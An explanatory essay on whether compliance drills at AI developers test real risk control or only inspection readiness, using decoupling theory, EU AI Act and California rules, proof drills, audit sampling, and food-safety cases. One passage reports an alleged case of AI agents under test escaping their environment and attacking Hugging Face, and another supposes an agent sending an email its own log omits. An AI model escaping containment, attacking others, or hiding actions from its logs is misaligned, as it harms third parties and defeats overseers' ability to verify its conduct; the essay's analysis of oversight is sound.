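# Whether compliance drills at AI developers measure real control of risk or only readiness for inspection

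## What a compliance drill tests and what decoupling means

A compliance drill is a practice run of a duty that an organization owes to a regulator or to its own policies. AI developers can run several kinds. In a document-retrieval drill, staff have a limited time to produce records that an inspector might request. In an inspection rehearsal, people playing inspectors also question staff and watch the system in use. A proof drill uses records to reconstruct one real decision that an AI system influenced. An emergency exercise practises the response to an incident, such as a forced shutdown or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model). It is an open question whether a good result in any of these drills shows outsiders how well the company controls its models' risks, and most of the evidence comes from older industries.

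Suppose an inspector visits a developer and asks for the risk assessment of a model that went on sale in the spring. A compliance manager finds the file in the document system and hands over a signed, forty-page report. The inspector records that this took twelve minutes.

The inspector has learned that someone wrote a report, that the manager knew where to look and that the folder permissions worked. These facts concern retrieval. Timing the retrieval doesn't test accuracy, meaning whether the report is true, or control, meaning whether the safeguard in the report works. The testers may have used an earlier version of the model, or the report may leave out a test that went badly. The inspector could discover this only by comparing the report with the test logs or talking to the testers. If the developer relies on a filter to block requests for help with making a pathogen, someone has to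 attack the filter to find out whether it works.

A company can do well on one of these and badly on the others. A team whose filter works may keep disorganized files and need two days to find anything, and a company with a well-run archive can produce a false report at once. An honest and complete report may describe a safeguard that fails without its writers knowing. A bad drill result is probably more informative than a good one. If nobody can find the risk assessment, it is hard to believe that managers relied on it when they decided to release the model. The twelve-minute result makes that failure less likely but doesn't change the likelihood of the others.

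### Who may ask, and for what

Developers have reason to expect such visits, or at least letters. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has given the European Commission powers over the providers of general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and coding agents. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A recent amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems but left these powers unchanged.

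*Article 91* of the EU AI Act (European Commission consolidated text, 27 July 2026) allows the Commission to request the documentation that the Act requires providers to draw up, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Each request sets its own deadline and warns of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company may let its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for what they send. It must therefore ensure that its answers are accurate, as well as retrieve the documents. The law sets no standard response time for a drill to train towards.

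Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, may evaluate a model if the provider's information is insufficient or if the office wants to investigate systemic risks across the Union. Of all the powers in the Act, this power to evaluate models comes closest to a test of control. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the details, entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. Evaluators may get access to the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and everything that the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission may also make the provider switch off logging that would track what the evaluators do, because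 a company that cannot watch a test will find it harder to prepare for the next one.

California took a different route with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which relies on the developer's own promises. A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as Public.Law reproduces it in the version of 1 January 2026, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish such a framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights, its response to critical safety incidents (which carry separate reporting duties) and its use of third parties to assess whether its mitigations work. The developer may not make a materially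 false or misleading statement about its compliance with the framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

The state's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties, and the law protects whistleblowers (Governor of California, 2025). The penalty can reach $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe's guide, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The section on frameworks does not provide for inspection visits, so proof of a breach would have to come from an investigation, an insider or an accident. Outside auditors may play a larger part, since Newsom signed two bills in September 2026 that set standards for third-party audits of AI systems (MLex, *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits*, 2026).

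SB 53 leaves much of the substance to the developer, which must describe how it sets its thresholds but is not required to set good ones. The good-faith exception also means that a developer does not breach the ban on misleading statements if it sincerely and reasonably believes in a framework that does not work. Organizational sociologists have studied organizations in roughly this position for almost fifty years.

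### Meyer and Rowan's argument

The central text on decoupling, *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), begins by distinguishing an organization's formal structure from its daily work. The formal structure is the organization's blueprint, made up of its departments, posts and programmes and the policies that tie them together. Field research repeatedly found that staff often broke the rules, managers took decisions that nobody implemented, and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything. These findings conflicted with the view of earlier theorists, following Max Weber, that formal structures spread because they coordinate complicated work efficiently.

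Meyer and Rowan argue instead that organizations adopt the structures considered proper in their environment. Law, public opinion, the professions and the courts' ideas of negligence help define what a responsible organization is expected to have. Meyer and Rowan call these shared beliefs myths because people take them for granted whatever the results, though a myth in this sense may well be true. An organization that adopts the approved structure gains legitimacy, which brings money and support that help it survive, whether or not the structure does anything useful. Meyer and Rowan's examples include the programmes that organizations adopted as safety and pollution became public issues.

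The approved structure then gets in the way of the work, because its rules are general and the work varies from case to case. A bus company, for example, must serve its required routes even when there are no passengers. An organization also faces conflicting demands from different parts of its environment. It could refuse the rules, cut its outside ties, admit that its structure does not fit its work, or promise reform. Meyer and Rowan think that none of these works for long. Refusal loses the organization support, isolation leaves it unable to manage its dealings with others, and both the admission and the promise concede that the present structure is defective.

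Organizations keep their formal structure separate from their actual work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Later research uses the word more broadly for a lasting gap between an organization's formal structure and what it does or achieves. Managers delegate the work to professionals, keep goals vague and count activity instead of results. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," as Meyer and Rowan put it. Close inspection would expose the gap, and it also insults people by implying that they may not be doing their jobs. Inspection therefore becomes a ceremony, and organizations rely instead on a "logic of confidence", in which everyone assumes that everyone else is acting competently and overlooks signs to the contrary. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government offices also accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because doing so is more stable than relying on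 inspection.

None of this requires fraud. Meyer and Rowan argue that the confidence is often sincere, and that people committed to the official picture work hard behind the scenes to keep things running. They take no position on whether decoupled organizations do worse overall. Their paper offers six propositions and suggests ways to test them, but it presents no data.

The theory implies that decoupling should be common where outputs are hard to inspect. Customers and governments can inspect each car that a manufacturer sells, but nobody can test a high-school graduate in the same way, so schools depend on certificates and trust. Meyer and Rowan place research and development units close to schools in this respect. An AI developer's safety work seems to belong there too, since nobody can count the disasters that a safeguard prevented.

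### Two kinds of gap

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy does little for its stated purpose. Bromley and Powell argue that the second kind has become more common and more consequential than the first, as demands for accountability push organizations to do what they say they do. When the link between means and ends is hard to see, they expect organizations to develop more complex internal structures, reform endlessly, and divert resources from their main goals.

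A lawsuit against OpenAI provides an alleged example of policy–practice decoupling in AI. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which followed in November, alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment. If a court agrees, OpenAI will have promised a level of oversight that it did not practise. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations, as Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. That accusation is also unproven, but it illustrates that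 no retrieval drill can measure whether a company wants to hand the document over.

In a hypothetical case of means–ends decoupling, a developer's safety framework requires tests of a model's hacking skills before every release. Staff always run the tests on the right version and write honest reports. But the tests consist of short puzzles, and the real danger lies in long attacks by many agents working together. An auditor who compared the policy with the practice would find no gap, but managers would still know little about whether the model was safe to release.

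Even the existence of a policy is weak evidence of its use. For *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofit organizations in the San Francisco Bay Area and asked whether they produced a strategy or planning document. Ninety-three had one or were writing their first. These documents varied enormously, and so did their use: some organizations had come to believe fervently in planning, while others struggled to put their plans into practice. The paper adds that it is unclear whether the wider spread of business methods among charities has reduced social problems, which is the means–ends question again.

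A completed compliance drill can be a case of means–ends decoupling. Suppose company policy requires a document-retrieval drill every quarter, perhaps with the thirty-minute limit that some guidance suggests. Staff hold the drill, record the time, reorganize the folder that slowed them down and find the documents faster the next quarter. Practice matches policy, and the archive has improved. If the purpose was to be ready for a request from the Commission, the drill has succeeded, which is useful because incomplete answers can lead to fines. But the drill does not make the models safer, and managers or regulators would be wrong to take the falling times as a sign that it does.

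The mistake is easy to make because retrieval time takes little effort to measure, is exact, and is almost certain to improve with practice, while none of this is true of the strength of a safeguard. Stricter enforcement may make matters worse, because a regulator that wants to be sure companies follow their policies will tend to favour uniform procedures that it can check. Those may be the wrong procedures in a field like AI safety, where cause and effect are hard to trace.

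### Audits that check the checks

In *The Audit Society* (1999), Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, shows how a whole system of inspection can end up in this state. He argues that political demands for accountability raised expectations of auditing beyond what auditors could deliver. Auditors cannot watch all the work, so they examine the organization's internal controls instead, and organizations arrange their work so that someone can audit it. In a hospital, such an auditor would look for a cleaning procedure, a supervisor who signs for it and a complete file of signatures, and might never check whether the floor is clean.

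Unlike Meyer and Rowan's organizations, which avoid inspection where they can, Power's are audited often. Bromley and colleagues still read these audits as decoupling, because organizations can confine them to special units with only loose ties to the organization's main goals. They quote a warning sign from Power, the creation or growth of departments whose job is to manage the external audit. By that standard, a compliance team that runs retrieval drills without the engineers who built the safeguards deserves scrutiny. The sign is weak by itself, since someone has to handle correspondence with the regulator.

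A document-retrieval drill adds a layer to the ones Power describes. The bottom layer is the safeguard, the next is the test of the safeguard, and the third is the record of the test. The drill checks whether staff can show that record to an inspector.

### The limits of the evidence

Nobody has published a measurement of how far this describes AI developers. No public dataset links their drill scores to safety outcomes, such as incidents, stolen weights or safeguards that failed under attack, and few drill results of any kind are public. This research gap extends beyond AI. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), a study of corporate social responsibility, calls on researchers to move on from studying whether companies carry out their programmes to studying how those programmes affect the environment and society.

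Food companies, hospitals, polluting plants and nuclear sites have had inspections and drills for much longer than AI developers, and in some of these fields researchers have compared how an organization performs for an inspector with how it performs otherwise. Their findings are indirect evidence about AI and should be applied with caution, particularly because failures at an AI developer can be harder to see. Contaminated food makes people ill within days or weeks, and health officials can count the cases. A weak safeguard on an AI model may cause no visible harm until someone makes a serious attempt to get past it, and until then the developer's records will look the same as those of a company whose safeguard works.

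## The thirty-minute document drill and the reconstruction of a single case

The thirty-minute limit comes from Standard Intelligence (2026), a company that offers a documentation platform for AI providers, deployers and their advisers. Its guide to the EU AI Act is private advice for providers of high-risk AI systems. The Act defines these systems mainly by use, and they include software that screens job applicants, scores credit or serves as a safety component of a medical device. *Readiness Capability*, one page of the guide, recommends an annual rehearsal called the "30-minute drill".

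Mock inspectors arrive with limited notice. They may be employees, but Standard Intelligence prefers outsiders who don't know the system. They use the Act's own wording, so staff asked for the records under "Annex IV point 2(b)" must work out that this means the system's design specifications. An engineer who files the same material under "model card" may not recognize the request. A coordinator times the replies, and the team has thirty minutes for each category of request. The mock inspectors also ask for logs from particular periods, question staff about how they manage risk and test for fairness, and watch the system in use. The exercise as a whole rehearses an inspection, and only the timed part is a document-retrieval drill.

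Standard Intelligence gives the example of a risk register that takes two hours to find because it sits in a personal file that only one employee knows about. Access can also fail if credentials have expired or the person with the password is on holiday. Standard Intelligence therefore recommends a read-only account that gives inspectors access to the evidence archive, the monitoring dashboards, the logs, the register of models and the past and current documentation, but not to proprietary source code or commercial contracts. A legal adviser activates the account every month to check that it still works, or a coordinator does so every quarter if it was set up by hand.

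After the rehearsal, the coordinator records each request, how long it took and any gaps. The gaps go into a register of faults that the company must correct, and the results go into the compliance file as evidence of record-keeping.

### When the high-risk duties begin

The Act doesn't set a thirty-minute deadline, and most of the duties that the drill prepares for do not apply yet. Standard Intelligence's documentation from March 2026 gave their start date as 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved that date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

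According to the regulation, the delay occurred because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonized standard, on quality management. A provider that holds the drill today is practising for duties at least a year away, with few official standards for what a good file looks like.

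The Act mostly affects leading AI developers through its separate rules for general-purpose models. They could still face an inspection of a high-risk system, because the amended Act makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a developer sold a recruitment tool, officials from the Office could enter the developer's premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and demand access to the system. The Office's requests for information carry deadlines and the risk of fines, as they do for general-purpose models. The Office can also impose daily penalty payments to compel a company to give an answer it has ordered, and it can fine a company for a misleading answer even when replying was voluntary.

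These developers have a reason to rehearse, but no public document shows that any of them uses the thirty-minute drill. Standard Intelligence has not published results from other companies either, so any judgement of the drill has to rest on its design.

### Reconstructing one decision

Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on the governance of large software systems, proposed a different drill in *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in The Regulatory Review in March 2026. Organizations would practise explaining what happened in one real case. His hypothetical firm uses an AI tool to sort customer complaints, some of them about safety. A reviewer asks why one complaint got a low priority, what information the tool used, who checked the result and what changed afterwards. The firm has an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no timestamped record that connects the complaint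 to the tool's output, any human review and the final routing.

In a proof drill, people from several departments assemble that record for one recent case. Bouzoukas requires four parts:

- an audit trail with the input, the system's output, the action that followed and any human edits, all with times;
- a record of the system in force, including the model version, its instructions, its important settings and the approvals for material changes;
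- a chain of reliance, which traces the inputs that shaped the outcome back to their sources;
- an accountability record, which names the person responsible and includes the checks, a snapshot of monitoring from the period and the reasons for any later changes.

An independent reviewer must be able to follow the file from start to finish. Bouzoukas suggests an initial window of 72 hours for some kinds of work and expects it to vary with the risk. If the team cannot complete the file, someone takes responsibility for the repair and the organization tests again. He limits the drill to cases in which a model's output changed a consequential step, because otherwise almost any use of software might qualify. He borrows the idea of the drill from cybersecurity exercises and reports no trial of it.

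The proof drill allows far more time than the thirty-minute drill because it requires much more. A company can keep a policy or a risk register ready for inspectors, but it cannot prepare a case file in advance without knowing which case they will choose.

### One risk assessment in both drills

Suppose the risk assessment for the model that went on sale in the spring concludes that the release was acceptable because a filter blocks requests for help making a pathogen. In testing, the filter stopped 490 of 500 such requests. A second AI model judged which answers were dangerous, so an AI output influenced the release decision and the case falls within Bouzoukas's scope.

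In the thirty-minute drill, a mock inspector asks for the assessment. The team may fail because the person who wrote it is on leave and nobody else knows where it is, because the inspector's account stopped working after a software update, or because the folder holds three drafts and none is marked as final. If the inspector also asks for the logs from the week of the tests, the team may discover that someone has deleted them. These faults are worth finding and most are easy to fix, but the team can't restore deleted logs without a copy.

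If the report arrives after twelve minutes, the team passes, whether or not anyone has read it. A capable mock inspector might then ask how the testers chose the 500 requests, and a poor answer would be a warning. But this questioning depends on the inspector's knowledge and has no pass mark.

The proof drill requires the team to work backwards from the figure of 490. The team must produce the requests, the answers, the grading model's verdicts and any verdicts that staff changed by hand. It must also identify the versions of the model, the filter and the grader. If the tests used an earlier version of the model than the one on sale, the version numbers will not match. An approval dated after the release would also stand out. The drill tests accuracy to some extent because it forces people to compare records they would normally keep apart.

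Reconstructing a case cannot detect a falsehood that all the records share. Suppose the testers ran three rounds, the filter stopped only 350 of 500 requests in the worst one, and someone removed that round from both the report and the logs. The remaining records would agree, and the file would look complete.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) analyses the same problem for AI agents that send emails on a firm's behalf. In its invented example, the agent's log is digitally signed, and each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, so later edits can be detected. The log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses. The firm's mail gateway, which another team runs, shows four from the same account. The signature authenticates the entries the auditor received, but it cannot show that there were no others.

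In their general argument, they compare two possible histories. In one, the agent did only what its log lists. In the other, it also broke the rule once and left no entry. Because the log is identical in both, an auditor who reads only the log cannot confirm by any method that the agent always obeyed. To confirm it, the auditor needs a record that the audited party does not write and cannot alter. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. Checks using a chain of fingerprints over the agent software's own log detected none of them, while checks using a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

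For the pathogen filter, the independent record could be the computing cluster's job history, if the safety team cannot edit it. The job history would show three rounds of tests where the file has two. Bouzoukas asks for records that a reviewer can check, but he does not explicitly require that someone outside the team wrote any of them. That requirement would make his drill much stronger.

Even when everyone has been honest, a filter can fail in ways that neither drill would reveal. For example, all 500 test requests might have been blunt questions in English, while a patient attacker could get the same answers by splitting a question into harmless-looking parts. The report would still be accurate about the tests that were run, the logs would be complete, and the team would find everything in minutes.

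| Fault | Thirty-minute drill | Proof drill |
|---|---|---|
| The report is in a private folder | Finds it | Finds it |
| The inspector's account has expired | Finds it | Finds it only if the reviewer uses that account |
| The test logs are missing | Finds it if the inspector requests them | Finds it |
| The tests used a different version of the model | Usually misses it | Finds it if the records identify the versions |
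| Someone removed a bad result from all the team's records | Misses it | Misses it without an independent record |
| The filter fails against a skilled attacker | Misses it | Misses it |

### How many cases are enough

A proof drill examines one case, which may be unlike the others. Let *f* be the share of an organization's cases that lack proper records. A case drawn at random then has proper records with probability 1 − *f*. If the pool is large, each draw hardly affects the next, and the probability that *n* cases all have proper records is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one gap is therefore

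1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 10 percent of cases lack proper records, a single drill has a 10 percent chance of revealing the problem. Four drills, one each quarter for a year, raise the chance to 34 percent. Reaching about 90 percent takes 22 drills, or five and a half years at one per quarter, and an AI developer will have replaced its models several times by then. If half the cases lack proper records, four drills will reveal the problem 94 percent of the time. If only 1 percent do, a 90 percent chance requires 230 drills.

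A few proof drills can expose an organization whose record-keeping has broken down, but they will probably miss an occasional gap. If 5 percent of cases lack proper records, a random sample of 22 will still contain no failures about a third of the time. A developer that releases six models a year can reconstruct all six release decisions, so sampling matters mainly for the actions of AI agents, which may number in the millions. Software could check every record of those actions for missing fields, and people could reconstruct a random sample in full.

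The formula also assumes that the reviewer notices every gap in the cases drawn. If the reviewer notices only a share *s* of them, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − *sf*)ⁿ. With *f* at 10 percent and *s* at one half, the reviewer needs 45 cases instead of 22 for a 90 percent chance. For a false report that agrees with all its supporting records, *s* is zero, so the chance of discovery is zero however many cases the reviewer examines.

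All of this depends on random selection. If the company picks the case, it needs only one good file to pass every time, whatever the value of *f*. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a team asked to reconstruct "a recent case" will probably think of one it remembers well, which is likely to be one that somebody handled carefully. When a supervisor runs the exercise, Bouzoukas has the supervisor request the case, but he does not specify who should choose in an internal drill or how many cases are enough.

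The list the case comes from also matters. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the agent's log has no entry for the fourth email, so a random draw could select that email from the gateway's list but not from the log.

Knowing the sample in advance can do as much damage as choosing it, as a scandal at the accounting firm KPMG showed. In 2014, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects US audit firms, found that 46 percent of the KPMG audits it had inspected were deficient, according to the law firm Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019). KPMG partners responded by recruiting people from the PCAOB who helped them obtain confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found in its order that KPMG personnel used one such list in 2016 to revise the working papers of some of those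 audits. KPMG's inspection results improved substantially.

KPMG's staff revised the papers after the firm had issued its reports on those audits, so the better results do not show that the audits were any better when investors relied on them. Although the 46 percent is not an estimate for all of KPMG's work, because the board selected audits by its own criteria and not purely at random, the lesson for sampling is the same.

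A 72-hour window gives a company a similar opportunity on a smaller scale, because once the team knows the case, it can write a missing approval or add a reason that nobody recorded at the time. An organizer can reduce this risk by having someone outside the team copy the records before the organizer announces the case. Similarly, the AI Office can order companies it supervises to keep data and documents that it needs.

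### Why retrieval is still worth testing

A defender of the thirty-minute drill can fairly reply that a report has to be found before anyone can check it. In *Training Records and the Limits of Compliance Evidence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Thomas Loglisci, a doctoral candidate in education, makes the broader case that inspectors need records to verify that an organization took the steps the rules require. A training record can show who attended, when and what the course covered, but not how supervisors reinforce the training or whether staff use it in their daily work. Loglisci wants regulators to read records more carefully and use them as a starting point for further questions, but does not ask for more paperwork.

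A missing record can have serious consequences even if nobody did anything wrong. In another part of Zhao and colleagues' example, the firm's policy requires a person to approve each email with an attachment before the agent sends it outside the firm. The firm lost the server log that should contain the approval for one email when it moved its storage, so an auditor cannot tell whether anyone approved it. Zhao and colleagues classify the question as undecidable and treat the lost log as a separate record-keeping fault. They also show that an accusation needs good records, because a single unapproved email can disprove the claim that a person approves every one only if the log of approvals is complete.

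Retrieval failures seem to be common among companies that use AI. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Abhishek Sharma, who founded the firm Move78 International, describes assessing about a dozen organizations that use high-risk systems. Their compliance teams usually could not produce, within a week, an internal record of how the organization used each system. Most medium-sized companies had policies for keeping logs, but they often lacked proof that the policies covered the AI systems in question and that someone knew how to retrieve the logs. These are one practitioner's impressions, and they concern customers of AI companies, so they give no failure rate for developers. But they suggest that a retrieval drill can find real faults, even with a limit much longer than thirty minutes.

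How much a failure reveals depends on its cause. A drill failure caused by an expired password is weak evidence about whether the pathogen filter works. Discovering that nobody ever wrote a risk assessment is far more serious, because it means managers released the model without one. Sharma blames many gaps on a mistaken belief that the vendor's documents would be enough, and Bouzoukas warns that a failed proof drill is "not proof of wrongdoing". A useful drill report would therefore give the reason for each failure as well as the time taken.

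Speed matters when harm is already spreading, which is why the food industry times how long it takes to trace contaminated products. If an AI agent is attacking another company's computers, staff may need to know within minutes which version is running and who can stop it. A written request from the AI Office is less urgent, and an answer in thirty minutes may be no more useful than one the next morning.

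### When the result becomes evidence of compliance

Standard Intelligence files its drill results with its other evidence, which changes the reasons for holding the drill. Its *EU AI Act Technical Documentation* (2026) advises that a thorough compliance file and a cooperative attitude "will materially reduce penalty exposure", because authorities consider mitigating factors when they set fines. This is the company's reading of the Act, and how much weight authorities will give to drill results is unknown. Still, managers who accept that reading have a financial reason to want good results on file.

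To find faults, a drill needs difficult requests, made at awkward times to people who haven't prepared, but easy requests with plenty of warning are more likely to produce favourable evidence. Standard Intelligence's *Inspection Readiness Pack* adds to this problem by having the same person, the conformity assessment coordinator, assemble a package of documents in advance, with translations where an authority requires them, then time the drill and document the results. Such a package is sensible preparation for a real inspection, but if the mock inspectors ask only for what it contains, the drill tests only whether staff can retrieve documents that were already assembled. The mock inspectors would learn more by asking for the logs from an hour they picked that morning.

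KPMG's staff also cheated on internal training exams by sharing answers and manipulating test results, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). A document-retrieval drill at the firm could have produced the exam records on time, but some of those records would have misrepresented what the staff knew.

Standard Intelligence provides some protection against this incentive. It states a preference for outside inspectors and calls for gaps to be recorded and assigned to someone for repair. Bouzoukas's retest also helps if the organizer draws a new case. Passing with the same file the team has just repaired shows only that the repair worked. Authorities could weaken the incentive further by giving no credit for fast times and some credit for faults that a company found, explained and fixed.

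## Food safety: timed tracing of products and high audit scores

Food companies run mock recalls, which resemble the thirty-minute document-retrieval drill. Someone picks a batch of product, and staff must work out where its ingredients came from and which customers received it. The difference is that in a real recall, people may go on eating contaminated food while staff search.

In a mock recall, a company that bags lettuce might pick one lot, a production batch with its own code. Staff trace the lot one step back, to the farms that supplied the leaves, and one step forward, to every customer that received it. Then they check the quantities. If the plant packed 2,000 cases and the records show 1,900 shipped, 60 in cold storage and 15 thrown away, 25 cases are missing, and in a real recall nobody would know who had them. The quantity check makes a mock recall more demanding than a plain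 retrieval drill, because it can expose records that are easy to find but wrong.

Private certification schemes generally expect suppliers to finish such a trace within hours, but US law allows longer. Rules that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in December 2004 require most food businesses, though not farms, to record the immediate source and recipient of their food and the companies that transported it. They must produce those records within 24 hours of an official request.

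A trace can succeed on these terms and still be of little use. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Traceability in the U.S. Food Supply* describes how much tracing systems vary. Some follow food from the shop back to the farm, while others stop at a key point in production. Some identify the minute of production, and others only a large area, such as all the farms that supply one grain elevator. A company's mock recall usually goes one step back and one step forward, and staff can pass it by correctly naming a hundred farms that the food may have come from.

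### Forty products and five complete trails

*Traceability in the Food Supply Chain* (2009) describes a test of whole supply chains by the Office of Inspector General, which audits the US Department of Health and Human Services, including the FDA. The office's staff bought 40 food products and tried to trace each one back to the farm or the US border.

The investigators chose ten kinds of food after consulting FDA officials, including eggs, milk, flour, tomatoes and bottled water. They bought one of each in the New York, Chicago, San Francisco and Washington areas, always from a different shop and under a different brand, and preferred lesser-known brands. The sample was not random, and the Inspector General did not generalize from it to the whole food supply. But the companies had no say in which items the investigators bought.

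The investigators asked each shop for its source, then asked that source for its own, and so on up the chain. They contacted 220 facilities, including 84 farms, and asked the farms to confirm what their buyers had said. Three shops never replied, and the investigators replaced those purchases, which may have made the results look slightly better than they should.

The investigators could trace only five of the 40 products through every stage: three cartons of eggs, a container of yogurt and a bottle of water. The eggs were easy to trace because each carton had gone straight from a farm to a shop. For another 31 products, the investigators could name only the facilities that had probably handled them, and for the last four (a tomato, a bag of ice, a bottle of juice and a bottle of water) they couldn't name even probable facilities. One storage company didn't know which farms had contributed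 to a bag of flour, so it listed every farm that had delivered wheat during the previous harvest season.

The companies' records also fell short of the law. Of the 118 facilities that had to keep them, 70 (59 percent) could not supply all the required details of their sources, recipients and transporters. But a missing telephone number counted as a failure, and only six facilities supplied nothing. Details of recipients, which matter most for a recall, were incomplete at 52 percent of the facilities that had to identify them, compared with 20 percent for sources. A quarter of the managers who answered the question did not know that the requirements existed.

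Broken rules explain only part of the failure to trace specific products. The law required processors, packers and manufacturers to record lot codes, but only if the codes existed. Two of the 38 such facilities that the investigators interviewed broke this rule. Distributors, storage companies and shops had no such duty. Of the 44 distributors, wholesalers and storage companies, 30 kept no lot information, and neither did any of the 21 shops. An ice manufacturer also complied, because it never divided its output into lots and so had no codes to record. This is close to means–ends decoupling, because companies could follow the rule and still leave investigators unable to trace the food.

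Long supply chains make the problem worse. If each of *k* companies has probability *p* of connecting a product to the right lot, and their records fail independently, the chance of a complete trail is *p*ᵏ. For four companies at 90 percent each, that chance is 66 percent, so about a third of traces across the whole chain would fail even if each company passed nine mock recalls out of ten.

The investigators could not verify that a facility had named all its sources and recipients, so an omission could have gone unnoticed, as it can in the logs of an AI agent. They also made only one search per product and had no real recall for comparison, so their results cannot show whether companies that are quick in mock recalls are also quick in real ones.

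The exercise does give companies a reason to practise retrieving records. Managers described searching through large numbers of paper records, or through separate systems for incoming and outgoing goods, and a mock recall would reveal both problems. The Inspector General recommended that the FDA encourage mock recalls, and also wanted the agency to seek the power to request records at any time. At the time, the FDA could demand records only when it reasonably believed that a food posed a serious health threat, so the first official test of a company's records might come during an emergency.

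### A score of 96 percent before an outbreak

Tracing starts after something has gone wrong. Retailers often rely on audits to judge whether a supplier is likely to prevent contamination, but a 2011 case shows that a high score can badly mislead them.

In July 2011 a private auditor gave Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Colorado, a score of 96 percent and a "superior" rating. Within weeks its melons were causing an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection. By the official count in early 2012, 146 people in 28 states had fallen ill and 30 had died, according to CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012), which describes an investigation by staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

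FDA inspectors visited on 10 September and took 39 samples inside the packing facility. Thirteen contained listeria that matched strains from the outbreak. The FDA's *Environmental Assessment* (2011) describes water pooling on the floor near the packing equipment and a drain that workers could not reach to clean properly. Dirt remained on parts of the washing and drying machinery even after the farm had taken it apart and sanitized it. The farm also put warm melons into cold storage without cooling them first, which may have allowed condensation to form and listeria to grow. All the field samples were negative, so the contamination probably happened in the packing facility.

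In August 2010 the president of Bio Food Safety, a subcontractor of the auditing company Primus Labs, inspected the farm and gave it a score of 95 percent. The owners asked him how they could make it safer. He thought the recirculating water in their cooling machine might be a problem and advised them to replace the machine. Partly on his advice, they bought second-hand equipment that had previously handled potatoes. The FDA later found this equipment hard to clean.

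The farm put chlorine in its wash water in 2010. In July 2011, another auditor from Bio Food Safety noted that the water contained no chlorine or other antimicrobial. He also recorded "major deficiencies", including a lack of hot water for washing hands, but the farm's score was one point higher than the year before.

The scoring rules help explain this. Bio Food Safety's president told the committee that companies lost points for breaking FDA regulations but not for departing from FDA guidance, because "guidelines are opinions". The FDA had no specific regulations on processing cantaloupes, only draft guidance from 2009. The farm therefore probably lost no points for using untreated water.

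The water's contribution to the outbreak is less certain. FDA officials told the committee's staff that the equipment and the decision not to chlorinate were two probable causes. But the FDA's written assessment, published in October 2011, does not list the lack of chlorine among the likely factors, so the evidence that the equipment contributed is stronger.

The president of Primus Labs told the committee that the company's audits checked whether a client met the industry's current baseline standards and were not meant to push the client towards best practice. Yet retailers often used such audits to make sure that the food they bought was safe, according to an Associated Press report, Salon's *Food Facility Audits Largely Ignore FDA Guidance* (2012). The auditors, whose client was the farm, had not intended their scores to give retailers that assurance.

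Staff at Jensen Farms could have passed a document-retrieval drill perfectly, producing the audit in minutes with its accurate note about the wash water, while the farm still lacked control of the risk. A buyer would have learned more from the auditor's comments than from the total score. The same could happen in an inspection rehearsal at an AI developer if the mock inspectors score only compliance with the binding text of a law, particularly while official standards are incomplete. A tester's note that nobody has tried long, multi-step attacks on a filter might not lower the company's score.

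One farm is enough to show that a superior rating does not guarantee safe food, but not how often the ratings are wrong. Democrats on the committee cited two similar cases, a peanut processor and an egg producer whose products caused outbreaks soon after private auditors had rated them highly. All three cases became known because people fell ill. To judge the ratings in general, investigators would need contamination rates at sites with high and low scores, including the many where no outbreak occurred.

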